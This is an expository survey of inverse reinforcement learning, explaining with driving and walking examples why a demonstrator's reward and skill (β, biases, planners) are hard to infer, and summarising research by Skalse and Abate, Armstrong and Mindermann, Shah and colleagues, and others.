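Shaping and redistribution don't affect which policies are better as long as road conditions stay the same. But if half of all mornings are jammed, the driver who hates jams averages 0 on route A, while the one who likes them averages 7.5. Even a much smaller change can have this effect. A reward of 126 for a clear run and −474 for a jam also averages 6 when 20% of mornings are jammed, but exactly 0 at 21%. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any actions whose chances of leading to each next state have changed, a reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and have any average under the new conditions.

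This is a worst case, and it requires extreme rewards. An observer who found it absurd that anyone would mind a jam that much could give such rewards a negligible prior. That would remove much of the danger in practice, although, as with β, the improvement would come from the prior, not the choices.

### Assuming the wrong β

In practice the observer often just assumes a value for β, as Ramachandran and Amir did. Because of the scale ambiguity, a wrong value multiplies every inferred difference in reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. If Ann's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the differences double, and ten minutes appear to be worth £1 to her instead of 50p.

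Skalse and Abate formalize this in a theorem about misspecification. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly, as long as the demonstrator follows the same model with some other β. The true β may even depend on the demonstrator's reward. They also prove that no other departure from the model has this guarantee. Both results also hold for the soft model.

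A β that varies from state to state is one departure that can cause trouble. Suppose Ann makes one choice in town and one on the motorway each day, and a mistake costs her £1 in either place. Her β is 1 in town and 3 on the motorway. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout will conclude that motorway mistakes cost her £3, since she avoids them much more reliably. Now compare two drivers who make the same daily choices. The first goes wrong only in town, but does so every time, and the second goes wrong only on the motorway, half the time. The first loses £1 a day and the second loses 50p. Under the inferred reward they lose £1 and £1.50, so the observer wrongly ranks the first driver above the second.

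The observer would still find Ann's best policy, which is to make no mistakes anywhere. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values recovers the right best policy even if the demonstrator's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and in every state takes the best action more often than any other. If several actions tie for best, the demonstrator has to take them equally often.

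A demonstrator who follows the soft model can fail even this test. Suppose the driver can go to work by a direct road or by a road that later splits into two routes. Let β be 1, and let each of the two routes be worth 0.1 less than the direct road. The soft model adds a bonus of 0.69 for having two routes, which outweighs the 0.1 loss, so the driver takes the road that splits on 64% of trips. An observer who interprets this behaviour with optimal Q-values will wrongly infer that the road that splits is better than the direct road.

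Getting the demonstrator's patience wrong can do more harm than getting β wrong. The bonus and penalty for the bridge cancel when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.95, the penalty is worth 9.5 against a bonus of 9, so each crossing leaves Ann 0.5 worse off. Had $\Phi$ been 10,000 on the bridge instead of 10, each crossing would leave her 500 worse off, yet an observer who assumes 0.9 would still find that the reward fits her driving perfectly. Skalse and Abate measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the largest possible error. They prove that if actions affect what happens next and the assumed and true values of γ differ at all, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. This is again a worst case, but they also point out that researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which value lies behind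 a given policy. In separate work, Skalse and Abate show that for people who discount hyperbolically, like the gym member who never exercises, behaviour may not reveal even the best policy.

The preferences of a nearly random demonstrator are also hard to infer. If somebody takes A on 50.5% of mornings, an error of one percentage point in the estimated frequency can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this problem, and trace it to rewards very close to zero. They suggest excluding such rewards, since few people are indifferent to everything. But a tiny reward with an ordinary β produces the same behaviour as an ordinary reward with a tiny β. Excluding tiny rewards therefore only helps if the observer can also exclude tiny values of β, which may not be possible when the demonstrators are novices.

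### Assumptions that fix the scale

The simplest way to separate skill from reward is to choose a fixed scale for the reward. If we set the difference in reward between the best and worst routes to 1 for everyone, Ann's β is 1 and Ben's is 3. This assumes that the choice of route matters equally to both of them.

The estimate also depends on the worst option. Suppose a third route takes 40 minutes longer than A, and Ann almost never takes it. Setting the new range to 1 shrinks the difference between A and B to 0.25 and raises Ann's β from 1 to 4, although her driving hasn't changed. Two people's normalised βs are therefore comparable only if they faced the same options.

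In tasks with several steps, the observer must remove the effect of shaping before measuring the reward's size, because a large enough $\Phi$ can make individual rewards arbitrarily large without changing anyone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate replace all reward functions that differ only by shaping or redistribution with a single representative, then divide that representative by its size. One measure of size they allow is the difference in expected total reward between the best and worst policies.

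A second approach is to add a reward that the observer already knows. Suppose the council puts a toll of 70p on route A. If ten minutes are worth £1 to Ann and her β is 1, route A is worth only 30p more to her than the other route, and she should take it 57% of the time. If ten minutes are worth 50p and her β is 2, route A is worth 20p less, and she should take it 40% of the time. The observer could therefore tell the two cases apart from a log of mornings with the toll.

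The known reward can also come from a separate test. Suppose Ann gets £1 whenever she picks the shorter of two routes on a map, and she succeeds 88% of the time. Her β in the test is then 2 per pound. If the observer assumes it is also 2 on the road, Ann's choices there imply that ten minutes are worth 50p to her. But she may find maps easier to judge than traffic, or concentrate harder while somebody is watching. If her β on the road is 1, ten minutes are worth £1 to her, twice the observer's estimate.

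Another drawback of money is that it matters more to some people than to others. If Ann is much richer than Ben, she may care little about the toll and so get a low β per pound for reasons unrelated to her driving.

The observer can also compare several demonstrators who share a reward. If ten minutes are worth the same to Ann and Ben, his β is about three times hers, whatever that value is. Observing more colleagues would reveal more ratios between βs but never the absolute value of any β, because multiplying the shared reward by $c$ and dividing everyone's β by $c$ leaves the predicted choices the same.

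We can partly test whether Ann and Ben share a reward by adding a third route. If they do, Ben's log-odds for each pair of routes should be three times Ann's. If the ratio is three for one pair and one for another, the two drivers want different things. But if it is three for every pair, Ben may simply care three times as much about everything.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes weaker knowledge of skill. Its example is a racing company that studies its professional drivers but also has test drivers and trainees. The observer watches one optimal demonstrator and several inferior ones, and knows a limit ξ on how much less total reward each inferior demonstrator earns than the optimal one. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the optimal demonstrator takes one action and an inferior demonstrator always takes another, and everything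 afterwards is the same, the two actions can differ in reward by at most ξ.

The bound from Poiani and colleagues is easy to combine with the Boltzmann model, though they don't use that model themselves. Suppose an expert always takes route A, and we know that Ann loses at most 0.1 per morning on average. She takes B 27% of the time, so 0.27 times the gap is at most 0.1, and the gap is at most 0.37. Since β times the gap is 1, her β is at least 2.7. Without the bound, the limit on rewards would allow any β of 1 or more. Her β still has no upper limit, because the gap could be arbitrarily small. The same bound wouldn't help with Ben. He takes B so rarely that the bound allows any gap up to 2, and the limit on rewards already keeps the gap to 1 or less.

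Poiani and colleagues point out that inferior demonstrators generally narrow down the reward most when they behave very differently from the expert but do almost as well. They also prove that using this information can take considerably more data, especially when the inferior demonstrators behave very randomly. The bound on their loss relies on rewards having a fixed range, because losing at most 0.1 would mean little if the observer could multiply every reward by ten.

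Watching the same person in a second environment resolves part of the ambiguity. Suppose an observer suspects that Ann gains 9 whenever she drives on to the bridge and loses 10 whenever she tries to leave it. The gain and the later loss cancel out as long as every attempt to leave succeeds. Then roadworks make half of the attempts fail, and she loses 10 each time she tries. As she approaches the bridge, the expected penalties now count as a loss of about 16, more than the 9 she gains, so she should start to avoid it. If she doesn't, the observer can rule out this reward.

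Cao and colleagues prove that, if β is known, the policies for one reward in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment also suffice. Identification fails when a single false reward is a shaped version of the true one in both environments, which is easy to see using *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider experts who share a reward but act in different environments. They assume each expert is soft-optimal, which excludes unequal skill.

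These observations do not determine the scale of Ann's rewards. Doubling her rewards and halving her β leaves her behaviour unchanged both before and during the roadworks, because the proof applies to each environment separately. The observer could follow her through a hundred cities and learn exactly how she ranks every road without learning whether she chooses precisely or just cares a great deal about which road she takes.

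### When the scale matters

A machine that only drives the commute should take route A whatever the scale of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank every policy in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Choices leave shaping and redistribution undetermined even when β is known, and an unknown β adds only the multiplication. Not knowing the demonstrator's skill therefore does no harm if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model and the machine wants the best policy for the same roads.

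The scale does matter when the machine must weigh the inferred reward against something else. Suppose that hearing advice each morning annoys Ann as much as losing 20p, and that she always follows it. She takes the slow route 27% of the time, so if ten minutes are worth £1 to her, the advice saves her 27p on an average morning and the navigation assistant should give it. If ten minutes are worth 50p, the advice saves her less than 14p and the assistant should not give it. The log is the same in both cases. Petrol, tolls and the risk of an accident raise the same difficulty if the log does not already reflect them.

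Comparing different people's rewards also requires knowing how skilled each person is. Suppose Ann and Ben share a car and must choose between options A and B. Judging by their past choices, Ann prefers B with log-odds of 1 and Ben prefers A with log-odds of 3. Each person's log-odds are their skill, β, multiplied by the difference in reward between the options. If they are equally skilled, Ben has three times as much at stake, and a machine built to maximise their combined reward should choose A. If Ann's β is a fifth of Ben's, she has more at stake and the machine should choose B.

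Comparing Ann's and Ben's skill is hardest because the scale of their rewards is unknown. If ten minutes are worth £1 to Ann and £3 to Ben, both have a β of about 1, and she makes more mistakes only because they matter less to her. If a driving school offered her extra lessons because of the log, it would be teaching someone who already judges routes as well as Ben does.

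## When mistakes are systematic

In the Boltzmann model, Ann is always more likely to take the route she prefers, and her mistakes are random slips. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, for a reason. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random slips can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

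To describe such people, we can replace β with a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy, errors included:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The Boltzmann rule with a particular β is one planner, and the gym member's way of planning is another. The observer sees the policy π and has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. A good estimate of $p$ would describe skill more fully than β does, because it would include which mistakes the demonstrator makes as well as how many.

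### Five accounts of Ann

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little a policy reveals about the reward if the planner could be anything. It considers the easiest case for the observer, who knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose the observer knows for certain that Ann takes route B whenever she needs bread and route A otherwise. All of the following accounts fit her behavior perfectly.

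| What Ann wants | How she chooses | Her skill | What a machine serving her should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save time, and to buy bread when she needs it | Takes the best route | Perfect | Take B on bread mornings, A otherwise |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | She has nothing to get wrong | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes the best route | Perfect | Copy her |
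| To avoid doing what she does | Takes the worst route | As bad as possible | Do the opposite |
| To waste time, and to go without bread when she needs it | Takes the worst route | As bad as possible | Take A on bread mornings, B otherwise |

Most people would give the first account. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the next three fit every policy, and call them degenerate. The last reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. The same driving is either flawless or as bad as possible, depending on the account.

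Watching Ann during roadworks helped settle whether she liked the bridge, but it wouldn't help here, because a planner that doesn't use her reward on ordinary mornings may not use it during roadworks either.

The Boltzmann model also allows this mirror image if β can be negative. The earlier Ann's log shows that she took route A, the fast route, on 73% of mornings, and it contains nothing about bread. If saving ten minutes is worth £1 to her and her β is 1 per pound, she wants the fast route and weakly tends to choose it. If she would pay £1 to arrive ten minutes later and her β is −1 per pound, she wants the slow route and weakly tends to choose against her own wishes. Both versions predict 73%. This is the scale ambiguity with a multiplier of −1, which makes the best policy under one reward the worst under the other.

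A machine that considers every reward possible can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Suppose each route can be worth anything from −1 to 1. If A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, a machine that always takes A loses 2 compared with taking B. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy, some reward makes the machine lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

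### Whether the simplest account is the right one

The habit account seems contrived, and the usual way to avoid contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in this program.

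Armstrong and Mindermann start from the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits Ann. Applying that planner to that reward gives her policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate account. For the habit account, this addition is an instruction to return the policy whatever the reward. For the account in which Ann wants to do exactly what she does, it defines a reward of 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Each degenerate account is therefore at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair, where $c$ is the total length of the additions. They then argue that the account people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the simplest pair, so choosing the simplest account would rule it out. They prove the bound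 on the degenerate accounts but label the claim about the reasonable account a conjecture.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable account of Ann and everything else takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, since a language with Ann's tastes built in would favour the right answer only because its designer already knew it.

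The constant $c$ is a more serious difficulty. Twenty extra bits are trivial in a program, but under a simplicity prior they make an explanation about a million times less probable. Suppose the reasonable account is the shortest way to generate Ann's policy. The habit account would then have to contain it, as an instruction to do what somebody who wanted time and bread would do, and add that Ann wants nothing. That would make the habit account slightly longer, which could be enough to make it far less probable. So the proof that degenerate accounts are nearly the simplest doesn't show that they are more probable than the reasonable one, and Armstrong and Mindermann need their conjecture to show that.

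Their case for it is mostly qualitative, as they acknowledge. A reasonable account has to specify which parts of behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to give its size in each case. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person: when psychologists argued with participants about a well-known puzzle of rational choice, some changed their minds. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates what people want from how well they pursue it, and haven't found one.

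These points show that the reasonable account is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. The question is whether the account is longer than the shortest program for the policy alone. If human behaviour came from a reward and a planner, a program that described both might be the shortest one, and it would already include the facts about mistakes. The variation in people's judgements is better evidence for the conjecture. If the line between wants and mistakes depends on who draws it, the shortest program for Ann's driving is unlikely to contain the same line that she would draw.

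The case of the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the best action compares values and keeps the larger one. Changing it to keep the smaller one needn't make it any longer, and reversing the reward takes little more than a minus sign. If these changes added three bits, the prior would favour the first account of Ann over its mirror image by 8 to 1, and further observation of her driving would never improve those odds. If a machine chose between the two on simplicity alone, whether it helped or harmed her would depend on an arbitrary detail of notation.

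Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalising running time would count against the account that rewards Ann for doing what she does, if the reward has to recompute her policy for every action, but not against the habit account, which never uses the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate accounts in their pure form, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that an account could then use the habit in some states and the reward for doing what Ann does in the others.

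### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and can't get them from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One example is that people usually lean towards what they want, which would rule out the last two accounts of Ann. Requiring β to be positive builds this assumption into the Boltzmann model.

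Ruling out perverse planners isn't always enough to identify a demonstrator's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a full house. Her opponent can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting as if he holds it. If she wants the money and judges by the odds, calling makes sense because she expects to win. If she is in love with him, wants him to win, and judges by his confidence, calling makes sense because she expects to lose. The same call is therefore sensible under two exactly opposite rewards, because her beliefs differ too. Seeing how she reached the decision could show which reward she has, but only if the observer knew which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented the opponent's behaviour. Watching her play when she knew his cards would also help, although interpreting those hands requires further assumptions.

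One objection is that the same argument would undermine physics. A physicist explains the history of the world by laws and starting conditions, but could equally write the whole history into the laws and leave the starting conditions blank, and few people would doubt physics for that reason. Either version is enough for predicting events, but a machine serving Ann keeps her reward and discards her planner, so it has to separate the two correctly. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions and see whether the same laws hold, whereas nobody can change Ann's reward and leave her planner alone without already knowing which is which.

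Every inference about skill so far has needed assumptions, but in this problem observation can't correct a bad one. After 100 mornings, it hardly mattered whether the observer had initially thought Ann careful or careless, but an observer who started out convinced that she wanted to be late would still believe it after 10,000.

An observer might look for what all the accounts imply instead of choosing between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to a related problem, predicting what an AI system might do in new conditions when its past behaviour doesn't fully reveal its model of the world. A machine serving Ann could act only where every remaining account recommended the same thing. But the first account and its mirror image disagree every morning, so the machine would first have to rule out one of them.

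### Specifying the mistakes in advance

The observer can also list known human errors and infer which ones a person is making. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Each hypothesis in their model specifies what a person wants, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own changes of mind, and a β for the remaining noise. They compute a joint posterior over all of these, starting from uniform priors over limited ranges.

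In their main example, a walker heads for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An identical doughnut shop is closer to her starting point, so her route is a mistake whether she prefers doughnuts or the café.

Hyperbolic discounting explains this behaviour. Suppose she divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1+d$. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps from the start, the one on her route is 4, and the café is 6. Before discounting, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 12. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 12/7, or about 1.7, and the nearest doughnut 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop on her route, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 4.

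An observer who assumes this discounting and no noise can use her mistaken route to infer both a lower and an upper limit on how much she prefers the café. If the café were worth less than 1.75 times as much as a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop. If it were worth more than three times as much, she would have walked past the second shop.

Instead of being tempted, the walker may not have known about the nearer shop, or she may like the second one better. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain her route in their own words, without telling them what she knew or preferred. These two explanations were more plausible than temptation, both to the people and under the model. Temptation explains the route only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

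Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people three trips by one walker, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought she did. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the people may have been evenly split, although Evans and colleagues describe the 54% as a majority. The model's 59% also depends on its prior, and rises if the prior gives less probability to high levels of noise.

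Agreement with human judges suggests that the model is built on some of their normative assumptions, but it doesn't establish that the model is right. Such agreement may be the best standard available when there is no independent record of the walker's preferences. Evans and colleagues make finding another standard a priority for further work.

The method also depends on the list including the right errors. Shah and colleagues consider an observer who can explain the late student only by hyperbolic discounting. This observer might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine meant to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

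### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such lists by learning the planner itself. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so observing many tasks can reveal the planner. This alone doesn't exclude the mirror image, because a person could choose the worst option in every task. So they also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

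Economists use known rewards in a similar way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't identify a person's rewards, patience and beliefs all at once. But an analyst can assume that a player serving in a game wants to win it, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Together with some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, this assumption helps to identify those beliefs. If the analyst instead assumes that people's beliefs are accurate, their choices can reveal more about their rewards.

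Shah and colleagues tested both of their assumptions on simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator was optimal and five had systematic biases. Two of the biased demonstrators were hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw temptation. Another looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all.

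The learned planner was a neural network whose structure mirrors the steps of a planning calculation. When some rewards were known, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for another 1,000 tasks until the network reproduced the demonstrated policies. When no rewards were known, they trained the network to imitate 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

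Each method's score is the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally for the reward it inferred. The table gives the average score for the six noise-free demonstrators, the six noisy ones, and all twelve.

| Model of the demonstrator | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 75 | 85 | 80 |
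| Network that learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that started as optimal and then adapted | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planning calculation, nothing learned | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Both learned planners did better on average than the two networks with fixed assumptions. Even so, Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planning calculation with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation earned 98% of the maximum, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners.

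Their conclusion is too pessimistic about noisy demonstrators. The exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner on these demonstrators because it made wrong assumptions about them. It did better on average only when the demonstrator's actions contained no noise. An exact calculation with the right noise model might have beaten every other method in the table, but it would require knowing that model in advance.

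Shah and colleagues also tested a version of the network that adjusted its planner and rewards together from scratch, instead of starting as an optimal planner. Its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum, yet it predicted behaviour best. After the walls of the maze changed, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that began as optimal and only 26% for the exact calculation, which had recovered the reward almost perfectly. These figures are low partly because several actions are often equally good. An analyst who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that recovered the least reward and rejected the one that recovered the most. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an account can fit behaviour very well without capturing what the demonstrator wants.

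All of these demonstrators were simulated, and each used the same planner in every maze. Shah and colleagues warn that real people may have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on task-specific rules of thumb. If Ann misjudges traffic on her commute but not on holiday, a planner learned from her holiday trips would give the wrong correction for her commute.

A person who is still learning doesn't keep to one policy either. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that people are always close to optimal with one of two assumptions about where their learning leads. The first is that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that their average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. This allows a beginner to make any kind of mistake at first, but excludes somebody who goes on choosing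 the worst option forever. The second is that the learner's policy gradually approaches a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for several methods of inferring preferences, and show that in some cases no guarantee is possible.

### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choices

A Boltzmann driver's mistakes revealed how she ranked the routes below her favourite. If the observer knows her planner, her mistakes can also reveal how much she cares about the difference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a simple example with one state and two actions, much like Ann's commute. Suppose ten minutes are worth £1, £2 or £3 to Ann. If she never makes mistakes, she takes route A every morning in all three cases, so the observer learns nothing about which is true. If she follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, she takes A on 73%, 88% or 95% of mornings, and the observer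 can tell which value is right from a long enough log. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible values, complete knowledge of a perfect person's policy gives no information about the reward, while complete knowledge of a Boltzmann person's policy identifies it.

This extra information doesn't help on the commute, because A is the best route in all three cases. Chan and colleagues therefore add a two-state example in which conditions change. At first, one action leads to a state worth θ, which is 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other leads to a state worth −1. A perfect demonstrator always chooses the first action, whatever θ is. After the change, the first action always earns 0, while the second has a 2 in 7 chance of earning θ and otherwise loses 1. This gamble gains 1/7 on average if θ is 3 and loses 1/7 if θ is 2, so only an observer of the Boltzmann demonstrator would know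 whether to take it.

Both examples assume that the observer knows β, since otherwise the scale ambiguity returns. The result also assumes that the observer sees the policy itself, not just a sample of choices. With a β of 1, a driver who values ten minutes at £10 would take the slow route about once in 22,000 mornings, and one who values them at £11 about once in 60,000. Both rates are so low that an observer who saw only the drivers' choices could not tell the two apart over a lifetime of commuting.

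Systematic errors can also be informative. In one of Chan and colleagues' mazes, a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner heads for the distant reward in both cases. A shortsighted planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so this planner's choice reveals the nearby reward's value.

Chan and colleagues tested how common this is by simulating eight kinds of irrational planner in small random environments, with 64 possible rewards and an observer that had an exact model of the planner. With enough data, seven of the eight had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did. The exception was the planner that weighed gains and losses unequally. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that mistakes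 help in general.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver merged between two cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed half of the observer's uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed less than 1%. The farsighted drivers all merged in much the same way, whereas the shortsighted ones merged unless they cared enough about speed to go off the road and overtake.

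How useful a demonstrator is therefore depends on what the machine is learning. A behavioural cloner would do better copying the farsighted drivers, but a machine inferring the reward would learn more from the shortsighted ones, provided it knew how shortsighted they were. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to plan badly on purpose while they demonstrate. They have not tested this on real people, whose shortsightedness might differ from what the machine's model assumes.

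### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues also had the observer wrongly assume that the same irrational demonstrators planned according to the Boltzmann model with a β of 10. Inference became so much worse that the observer could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior.

Their measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who considers four rewards equally likely has an error of log 4, or about 1.4. If misleading evidence then lowers the probability of the true reward to 1%, the error rises to 4.6. This can happen in the mazes when a shortsighted planner walks to a nearby reward without considering a larger one further away. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the planner compared the two, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. Each time the planner repeats the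 mistake, the observer becomes more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Approximate models did much better. In many of the random environments, an observer who knew the type of error but not its strength still inferred the reward more accurately than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a slightly wrong type could be good enough. Some demonstrators ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. An observer who mistook either kind for the other still did better than one who treated the errors as noise.

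These tests favour the observer in one respect, because each demonstrator made only one kind of error, which fitted a simple formula. Real people make several kinds, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because they could not check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Asking people what they want wouldn't solve this, since the experimenter would have to assume how their answers relate to what they want. If the same biases affected both the answers and the behaviour, the two could agree and still misrepresent what people want.

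## Inferring reward and skill together

An observer who assumes a particular skill level or goal for a person may be wrong. The observer can instead infer both at once, but then needs another way to set the scale of the reward.

The problem is simpler when the observer knows the goal. In *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019) assumed that people in an online study were trying to complete a given task optimally. They expressed each person's expertise as a single number, based on how far the person's actions were from optimal, and updated it as the person continued. In 2020, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues studied people whose preferences the robot also has to infer.

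### One person at a time

In the simpler of their two methods, the observer lists some possible sets of reward weights and some possible values of β, then pairs every set of weights with every β. Bayesian inference gives each pair a posterior probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given β gives the posterior probability of that β.

The method fixes the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. The choices of the Ann who sometimes needs bread imply that β times the value of ten minutes is 1 and β times the value of a loaf is 2. Since the two weights must sum to 1, they are 1/3 and 2/3, and her β is 3.

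This β depends on the units, however. Suppose that Ben cares only about time, and that β times the value of ten minutes is 3 for him. Measuring time in different units gives these results for the same two drivers:

| Unit of time | Ann's β | Ben's β |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Ten minutes | 3 | 3 |
| One hour | 8 | 18 |

Ann appears seven times as skilled as Ben if the analyst measures time in minutes, but less than half as skilled if the analyst uses hours. Adding a feature that Ann cares about would also raise her β, because the same total weight would be divided among three features instead of two. The rule produces a single answer, but comparing people by it makes sense only if the analyst has a good reason for the choice of units and features.

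The second method draws samples from a continuous range of weights and βs. It requires only that the weights' absolute values sum to at most a limit λ. With λ = 1, Ann's β could be 3, or 6 with weights half as large, or 300 with weights a hundredth as large. The data and the limit together rule out any β below 3, but how probable each higher value is depends on the method's priors.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues argue that a robot should learn about a person's skill level as well as their objectives. If the robot holds either one fixed at a wrong value, its estimate of the other will be biased.

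Suppose Ann needs bread on a quarter of mornings, but the observer assumes that she never does. She takes route A on about 62% of all mornings, so the observer infers that β times the value of ten minutes is 0.47 instead of 1, which makes her seem less than half as precise as she is. Now suppose the observer knows about the bread but fixes β at 6 instead of 3, with time measured in tens of minutes. The weights can't shrink to compensate because they must sum to 1, and the best-fitting weights imply that a loaf is worth about 24 minutes to her instead of 20.

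Demonstrators who act almost at random are hard to tell apart even if the observer knows their preferences. If two actions differ in value by 1, people with βs of 0.2 and 0.1 choose the better one 55% and 52.5% of the time, respectively. The observer would need to see about 2,400 such choices, on average, before the evidence favoured the correct β by 20 to 1. Fewer choices would be enough if the actions differed more in value.

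### Several demonstrators and one shared reward

With several demonstrators, the observer can assume that they have something in common. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called IRLEED that gives everybody a shared reward with weights θ. Demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted version of it, with weights θ + ε$_i$, and has a personal rationality parameter β$_i$:

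$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the soft Q-value under demonstrator $i$'s distorted reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani call ε$_i$ the demonstrator's accuracy and β$_i$ their precision. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time has a large ε$_i$, and one who makes random mistakes has a small β$_i$. IRLEED extends ILEED, an earlier method by Beliaev and colleagues that has no term for a demonstrator's bias and ignores how actions lead to later states.

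The model has more unknowns than the data can determine. As in the proof of scale ambiguity, a demonstrator's policy depends only on the product

$$u_i=\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$$

With $k$ features, $u_i$ consists of $k$ numbers, so $N$ demonstrators reveal at most $Nk$ numbers. The model has $k$ unknowns in θ, $Nk$ in the biases and $N$ in the βs. Five demonstrators and ten features give 65 unknowns and at most 50 numbers to determine them.

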